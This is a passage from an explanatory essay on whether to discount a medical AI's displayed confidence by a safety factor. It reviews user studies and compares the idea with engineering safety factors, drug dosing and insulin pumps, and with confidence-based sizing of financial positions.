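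Multiplying by 0.8 turns the AI's numbers into 0.32 and 0.48, which are still in the wrong order for the suspicious doctor. To fix this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. A suspicious doctor would then see 0.7 and 0.5, and a doctor with low suspicion would see 0.1 and 0.7. The doctor has to give an opinion before the system shows the AI's confidence.

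The two researchers checked their theory against existing data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People advised by the AI beat the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, where the AI's confidence fitted well with their own. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers called for an experiment.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and then an AI's confidence. The researchers chose which cards people saw to control how well the AI's confidence matched the participants' own. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups. When their first guess was the worse one, participants in the two better-matched groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage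 points more often than those in the worst-matched group.

Changing only the AI's confidence numbers had a much smaller effect. When the researchers recalibrated them for the worst-fitting group, participants ended with the better guess about 2 percentage points more often. Even a correction designed around the user gave only a small gain in this game, and a constant factor doesn't take the user into account.

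### Do people learn to correct for a discount?

If an AI always understates its confidence, people may learn to add some back. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 lay people in four groups. Participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence in that answer, then judged whether the AI was correct. Because the puzzle had no right answer, they could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant. For one group, the researchers lowered the AI's stated confidence so far that the best strategy was to trust any answer with a confidence above 25%.

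People in that group were right 62% of the time in the first ten rounds and 88% in the last ten. The group with unshifted numbers improved from 62% to 86%, so the shift made little difference. According to Li and Steyvers's fitted model, participants at first took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 64% chance of being right, and after 50 rounds they took it to mean about 92%.

Doctors in hospitals have much less chance to learn. The participants found out immediately whether each judgement was right, whereas a doctor may find out weeks later, or never, that a patient had a clot. The task was also easy to learn, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%.

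Telling people about the bias didn't work well. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told one group that its AI was underconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Afterwards, 76% of that group recognised the underconfidence, compared with 29% in the first experiment. But they adopted the AI's advice only slightly more often (45% against 40%), and the AI improved their accuracy by only 7.0 points. A calibrated AI, introduced in the same way, improved accuracy by 12.5 points.

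This seems to have happened because the warning lowered participants' trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues compare this to people mistaking a coworker's lack of confidence for a lack of skill. Their warning gave the direction of the bias and an example, but not its exact size. Doctors told that the confidence had been multiplied by 0.8 could divide by 0.8 and might do better, but that would defeat the purpose of the discount.

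A discount on a displayed number changes decisions only as long as the reader doesn't correct for it. If the factor is 0.8, a doctor who has learned that 0.72 means 0.90 will act as before. If the hospital then changes the factor to 0.9, the same answer appears as 0.81, and a doctor who still adds a quarter will get more than 1. A discount applied at a gate keeps its effect because software, not the doctor, compares the number with the threshold.

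### Which number to show

An honest developer shows the confidence that best matches how often such answers are right. Lowering a model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.72 corrects an error if those answers are right 72% of the time. But if they are right 90% of the time, it gives the doctor false information, however good the intention, and the doctor may repeat it to a patient who is deciding about surgery. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should forbid developers from adjusting confidence to influence users, because someone could use the same technique against the user's interests, but they leave the question open.

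Showing only the raw number is also a problem, because medical models are often overconfident and high numbers encourage automation bias. Showing both, as in "0.90, or 0.72 after the safety factor", at least discloses the adjustment. But the two numbers always differ by the same proportion, so the second adds nothing about the patient, and the doctor still has to decide which one to believe. Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that some doctors, on seeing both, would trust the answer itself less. None of these studies tested a display with both numbers.

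A better design would show a calibrated estimate and state the hospital's requirement separately. For the first patient in the opening example, if the model is calibrated, the screen could show a 90% chance of a clot and note that the hospital requires about 94% for the system to treat a patient by itself. The decision is the same as with a factor of 0.8 and a gate of 0.75, but the doctor sees an accurate number, knows why the case needs a person, and can object if 94% seems too strict. This display is also untested, but it keeps the calibrated confidence that helped people most in Li and colleagues' experiments.

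When the AI's confidence falls below the gate, the hospital also has to decide whether the doctor should see its answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, hiding answers that were nearly all wrong raised accuracy by 5 points compared with showing them. If showing a right answer helps as much as showing a wrong one hurts, hiding answers makes sense only when more than half of them are wrong. If the model is calibrated, most of the answers that a factor of 0.8 holds back at a gate of 0.70 are right, so the doctor should usually see them. The case for hiding is stronger when the patient is unlike those in the training data, because the confidence may then be unreliable. In that situation, nearly half of the prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey wanted to see only the patient's data.

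Showing the model's reasoning may not protect doctors from its errors either. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, had three physicians compare answers from three versions of OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models on 315 cases. The physicians most trusted the version that looked things up and showed its steps, but they sometimes ranked its wrong answers first.

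Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's would preserve an independent opinion and make disagreement visible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's method already requires this step. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, participants made a preliminary decision first, and their confidence fell when the AI disagreed, which the researchers regard as a useful warning sign. But in about a fifth of the cases where participants kept their original decision, they were wrong and had missed a chance to correct it because they mistrusted the AI.

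## Safety factors applied to doses

Engineers have long applied safety factors to loads, and doctors have applied them to doses. Supporters of discounting an AI's confidence can reasonably cite that record, but reducing a confidence has different effects from reducing a dose.

### Safety factors in engineering

A structural safety factor is usually the ratio of the largest load a structure can bear to the load it will carry in use. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which engineers design to bear twice the largest load it will carry. This is the same as multiplying the bridge's calculated strength by 0.5 before comparing it with the load.

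Engineers often multiply the load by one safety factor and divide the strength by another, a method described in Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. Suppose the load is 100 tonnes with a factor of 1.5, and the strength is 240 tonnes with a factor of 1.2. The design passes because the adjusted load, 150 tonnes, is less than the adjusted strength, 200 tonnes. The starting values are usually pessimistic already, such as a strength that 95% of samples of the material would exceed.

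The alternative is to calculate the chance of failure directly. As TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* explains, once the load and the strength can each take a range of values, the structure has some probability of failing. Suppose a bridge's strength averages 200 tonnes and its heaviest load averages 100, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. If both follow a normal curve, the chance of failure is about 4 in a million. Doubling both standard deviations raises it to about 1.3%, although the safety factor is still 2. A safety factor alone therefore doesn't determine the level of safety, and neither does a factor applied to a medical AI's confidence.

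Hansson nevertheless defends safety factors. Engineers use them to guard against five sources of failure: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Probabilities for the first two can be estimated from data, but the estimates are unreliable at the extremes, where two curves that fit the same measurements can give very different answers. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or in the knowledge behind it, so the calculation can't easily correct for them.

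Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, while safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

A hospital that sets its confidence threshold from past cases has allowed for the kinds of error in those cases, but not for new ones, such as a fault in next year's scanner software. Discounting the AI's confidence adds a margin that might cover some of these new errors, which is probably the best argument for doing it.

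### First doses and opioid switches

When a new drug goes into healthy people for the first time, the usual safety factor is 10. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), which the FDA still lists as final guidance, sets out the calculation:

1. Find the highest dose that caused no significant increase in adverse effects in animals. Say this is 50 mg/kg in rats.
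2. Convert it to a human dose, normally by body surface area. For rats, this means dividing by 6.2, which gives about 8 mg/kg.
3. Do the same for the other species tested, and use the lowest result unless another species is a better guide to humans. If monkeys also tolerated 50 mg/kg, their figure would be 16 mg/kg, so the rats' 8 mg/kg stands.
4. Divide by 10. The first dose should be at most 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for a person who weighs 60 kg.

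The factor covers the possibility that humans are more sensitive than animals, and also effects that animals can't report, such as headaches. The guidance calls 10 "a historically accepted value", but evaluators should raise it if, for example, the drug caused irreversible damage in animals or harmed them without warning signs. They can lower it for a well-understood class of drugs whose side effects are predictable and reversible. The size of the change is largely a matter of judgement, but evaluators have to explain any departure from 10, especially a lower number.

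A healthy volunteer doesn't need the drug, so a dose that is too low does them no harm. It slows the trial, but the researchers can raise the dose for later volunteers if the first ones tolerate it. In the clot example's terms, C_FN is close to zero for the volunteer, so a large reduction is easy to justify.

Doctors make a smaller reduction when they switch a patient from one opioid to another. Conversion tables give the dose of the new drug that should relieve as much pain as the old one. But tolerance to the first drug carries over only partly to the second, so the full equivalent dose can be an overdose. Doctors therefore commonly cut the calculated dose by 25% to 50%. Take a patient on 60 mg of oral morphine a day. At the usual ratio of 1.5 to 1, the equivalent is 40 mg of oral oxycodone, and the reduction brings it to between 20 and 30 mg. (This shows the arithmetic only, since real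 conversions also depend on the patient's condition and other drugs.)

The multiplier here is between 0.5 and 0.75, not far from the 0.8 proposed for confidence. Unlike the volunteer, this patient suffers if the dose is too low, because the pain comes back and withdrawal may start. Doctors therefore prescribe extra doses to take when needed, and raise the regular dose if the patient needs them often. They usually make a larger reduction when switching a patient to methadone, because its strength relative to other opioids is hard to predict.

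### Insulin pumps that give part of a dose

Automated insulin delivery is the closest medical precedent, because the software calculates a dose and is designed to deliver only part of it. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that combine a continuous glucose sensor, a pump, and an algorithm that adjusts the pump. The pump delivers a steady background flow (basal insulin) and single larger doses (boluses). The user still has to request insulin for meals. Some systems also correct high glucose with automatic boluses, while others adjust only the background flow.

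The systems that give automatic boluses use different fractions:

| System | Share of the calculated dose | How often | Limit on one dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control-IQ | 60% | At most once an hour | 6 units |
| Loop | 40% by default | About every 5 minutes | 40% of the user's maximum bolus |
| oref1 | At most 50% | About every 5 minutes | By default, 30 minutes' worth of background insulin |

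Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* (2026) confirms the 60% for the current version, Control-IQ+. According to the maker's user guide for Control-IQ, the pump gives a correction if it predicts glucose of at least 180 mg/dL in 30 minutes and is already increasing the background insulin. It then aims for 110. Suppose the prediction is 210 and one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The full correction is (210 − 110)/50, or 2 units, so the pump gives 1.2. Tandem Diabetes Care explains that the percentage and the hour's wait are there to prevent "insulin stacking", in which a new dose adds to one that hasn't finished working. (Cambridge University Hospitals, which also gives the figure of 60%, notes that the calculation takes account of insulin still active in the body.)

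The pump may never give the other 0.8 units. If nothing else changed, 1.2 units would lower glucose to about 150, and the pump gives only its normal background flow when glucose is between 112.5 and 160.

Diabettech's *Understanding SMB and oref1* explains that oref1, an algorithm from the open-source OpenAPS project, limits each small bolus to half of the insulin required or 30 minutes of the regular background flow, whichever is less. If a user needs 2 units and the background flow is 1 unit an hour, the two limits are 1 unit and 0.5 units, so the pump gives at most 0.5 units in one bolus, a quarter of what the user needs.

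#### One dosing cycle

Loop, an open-source app that controls an insulin pump, has an automatic-bolus setting that gives part of a dose and can make up the rest later. LoopDocs' *Automated Adjustments* gives an example in which Loop predicts that glucose will end up at 200 mg/dL. The target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, so the full dose is 2 units. Loop first gives 40% of this, or 0.8 units. Five minutes later it takes a new reading, accounts for the insulin already given, and recalculates the dose.

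The table continues the example, leaving out the pump's rounding. The last column assumes that the first prediction was wrong, perhaps because of a bad sensor reading, and that glucose was really heading for 150. It shows where glucose would end up if Loop detected the mistake just after that dose and gave no more insulin.

| Minutes | Insulin still needed, as calculated | Given now | Total given | Final glucose if the prediction was wrong |
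| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 110 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 86 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 72 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 58 |

If the prediction was right, the user gets 92% of the dose within 20 minutes, so waiting does little harm. If it was wrong, giving all 2 units at once would have lowered glucose to 50, which is dangerously low. Giving only a fraction at a time allows Loop 10 to 15 minutes to detect the error before the total dose is enough to push glucose below 70, the usual limit for low glucose. Loop can also reduce the background insulin to offset part of an overdose.

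If nothing corrects the error, the doses still add up to nearly 2 units. The 40% factor slows the delivery without reducing the total, and it protects the user only because new readings keep arriving. Those readings quickly reveal a bad sensor value, but not a wrong setting for how strongly the user responds to insulin. In Loop's model, a dose works for six hours, so its effect is barely visible after ten minutes. LoopDocs' *Algorithm FAQs* says that Loop assumes the user's settings are correct and doesn't learn better ones.

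How cautious a fraction is also depends on the interval between doses. Two of Loop's 40% doses, given five minutes apart, deliver 64% of the original amount, which is more than Control-IQ's single 60% dose. Control-IQ then waits an hour before its next correction, although it can raise the background flow in the meantime.

OpenAPS's small boluses work in a similar way. In an example from AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, a person needs 1 unit, and the system might deliver 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units at five-minute intervals while temporarily stopping the background flow. OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)* describes this as giving a reasonably safe amount at the start and balancing it with less background insulin afterwards. BCDiabetes' *SMB and UAM*, a guide for users, says the total is the same as if the system had only adjusted the background flow. Here the fraction is part of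 a design that makes treatment faster.

An alternative setting in Loop varies the fraction of the recommended dose it delivers, from 20% when glucose is lower to 80% when it is higher. An overdose would do more harm when glucose is lower, so the setting reduces the dose more in that range, which a constant factor can't do.

#### What the trials can show

Systems like these work well. In the main randomised trial of Control-IQ, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either Control-IQ or an ordinary pump and glucose sensor for six months. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9 percentage points (about 13 minutes a day) lower with Control-IQ than in the other group.

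This result can't be credited to the 60%, because the trial compared whole systems. Control-IQ also predicts glucose half an hour ahead, raises background insulin when glucose is climbing and stops it when glucose is about to fall too low. Stopping insulin is a more obvious explanation for the drop in low readings. Researchers would have to compare 60% with, say, 40% and 100% in otherwise identical pumps to measure what it contributes. An automatic bolus isn't essential to the design either. A comparison by ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, includes a system that never gives one and instead raises background insulin to as much as four times its usual rate.

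Data from ordinary use support, if anything, less caution. Tandem Diabetes Care reports that, among 22,000 users, those with a stronger *correction factor* spent more time in the target glucose range, without more low glucose. The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin is expected to lower glucose, so a stronger factor is a smaller number and leads to larger doses. The company recommends starting with a factor of 1,700 divided by the user's total daily insulin, or lower, and replacing 1,700 with a number below 1,500 for people who struggle to take insulin for meals.

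For somebody who uses 40 units a day, those figures are 42.5 and 37.5 mg/dL per unit. Moving from one to the other makes each automatic correction 13% larger, just as raising the fraction from 60% to 68% would. A clinician can therefore undo part of the safety factor through another setting, much as people who see a discounted confidence can learn to add some back. (The analysis comes from the manufacturer and looked back at existing users, and people with stronger settings may differ in other ways.)

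Most of these systems are model-based controllers, which calculate doses with equations that people wrote and can check. A learned system, as DiabetesNet points out, learns its behaviour from past glucose and dosing data and is harder to explain. A controller like Loop also has no confidence score to discount. Its designers apply the 40% to the dose itself, so the pumps' good record isn't evidence about discounting a neural network's confidence.

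### When one limit has to suit everybody

A simulation of anaesthesia shows that dosing can also be too cautious. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, studied software that controls the flow of propofol, a drug that puts patients to sleep for surgery and lowers their blood pressure. They used models of nine real patients at higher risk, some of whom had a much stronger blood pressure response to the drug than others.

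The software had to bring each patient's depth of sleep to between 40 and 60 on a standard index without letting blood pressure fall by more than half. Yousefi and colleagues first gave the software a perfect model of each patient, and all nine patients fell asleep safely. Limiting the fall to 40% or 30% kept some patients from reaching the target range, even with a perfect model.

In an operating theatre, the software wouldn't know which model fits the patient, so the second version had to be safe for all nine at once. It tracked the blood pressure that each model predicted and held back the drug whenever the worst of the nine predictions approached the limit. Nobody's blood pressure fell too far, but one very sensitive model was enough to restrict the dose for everybody, and most of the patients never got enough propofol to fall asleep.

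The third version discarded any model whose predicted fall in blood pressure differed from the patient's measured fall by more than 17 percentage points. For example, it would discard a model that predicted a fall of 45% if the measured fall was only 20%. The first few minutes of data were enough to remove the outliers, and all nine patients then reached the right depth of sleep within the same blood-pressure limit. If the measurements can't rule anything out, or the sensor fails, the software keeps every model and remains as cautious as before.

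(The guarantee assumes that the patient's true model is one of those in the set, which was always so in the simulation. A real patient might resemble none of the nine.)

A discount set for the worst case has the same weakness as this safety limit, although the limit isn't a constant factor. A hospital that sets the discount this way sends many other patients to a doctor unnecessarily. In the simulation, quickly identifying which patients needed the caution worked better.

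### Amounts and gates

Multiplying a dose by a safety factor below one always changes the dose, but applying the factor to a confidence changes a decision only if the confidence falls below the decision threshold. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, formalize this distinction for finance, where a language model's confidence can determine either whether to buy a share or how much to buy.

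Some rules use only the order of the scores. If a trader acts on the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, any transformation that keeps the order selects the same predictions. In one test, Singh and Rezaeimanesh used temperature scaling to cut the calibration error from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04, and the selected predictions didn't change. They point out that this result doesn't apply to a fixed threshold such as 0.70, because rescaling the scores changes how many pass. The rule for medical AI has a fixed threshold, so discounting the AI's confidence has the same effect as raising the threshold.

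Rules that set an amount use the number itself. In the paper, the size of a position is proportional to 2c − 1, or zero if c is below 0.5. Here is what a factor of 0.8 would do to this rule and to a gate of 0.70:

| Confidence | Decision at the gate, before and after | Position size before | Position size after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | acts, acts | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | acts, acts | 0.80 | 0.44 |
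| 0.75 | acts, doesn't act | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | doesn't act, doesn't act | 0.20 | 0 |

The gate changes one decision out of four, while the sizing rule changes all four positions by much more than 20%. A designer who wanted doses 20% smaller would have to multiply the dose itself by 0.8, because multiplying the confidence that feeds into a dosing formula can change the dose by a very different amount.

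Singh and Rezaeimanesh also show what happens when somebody changes the confidence but not the rest of the system. They had nine language models predict share prices from news headlines, and fitted a scale that turned confidence into position sizes with a target of 5% annual volatility. With the models' raw confidence, volatility in later years averaged 9.8%. When they recalibrated the confidence but kept the old scale, volatility fell to 3.3%. Refitting the scale as well raised the return, after a penalty for risk, by 9.2 percentage points a year compared with the raw system. The equivalent for a medical AI would be a model update that changes every patient's dose without alerting anyone.

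When both systems readjusted their scale about once a month to keep risk on target, the benefit of the recalibration shrank to 1.6 points, which was statistically uncertain. This feedback made the exact confidence numbers matter less, as feedback does in an insulin pump. Readjusting the scale also cancels a plain safety factor. If a trader cuts every position by 20% and then readjusts the scale to the same risk target, the scale rises by 25% and the positions return to their original size.

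### How far the analogy goes

Because a medical AI may fail in unknown ways, a hospital has reason to want more protection than its calculations call for, but discounting the model's confidence isn't the only way to provide it. Hansson also describes an imaginary ship whose builder calculates that it is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would be a waste of money. Hansson would include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong. For medical AI, this supports keeping a doctor available to check and overrule the system, even if the model looks reliable, but it doesn't establish how high the gate should be.

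Extra strength rarely makes a bridge dangerous, and an engineer can add steel to a design that fails the check. A hospital can't strengthen an AI's answer about a blood clot that way, so it has to take the default action or get more information. Clausen and Cantwell note that safety factors in toxicology assume a smaller dose is never more likely to do harm than a larger one. That is reasonable for pollutants and for drugs in healthy volunteers. Discounting an AI's confidence would similarly assume that acting less often never does more harm, which is false for sepsis alarms and for most patients who probably have a clot.

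Insulin can also be given in small amounts, so a pump can start with 0.8 units and add more later, but a surgeon can't perform 80% of an operation and then see how the patient responds. For treatments that can be given in steps, a designer could copy the pumps more directly by having the AI start with a small, reversible step and then reassess, without having to change its confidence.

New measurements matter just as much. If an AI holds back because its discounted confidence of 0.72 is below the threshold for acting, looking at the same scan again will give 0.72 again. A blood test or a second scan could change the number, but someone has to order it.

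Sepsis alarms are more like the insulin pump, because Epic's software recalculates its score every 15 minutes. At Mass General Brigham, where a factor of 0.8 would raise the threshold from 9 to 11.25, a patient whose score goes from 8 to 10 to 12 would set off the alarm 15 minutes later than it would without the factor. But if the score stays at 10, the alarm never sounds, however many times the software recalculates it. Loop, by contrast, gives 40% of the remaining dose each time it runs.
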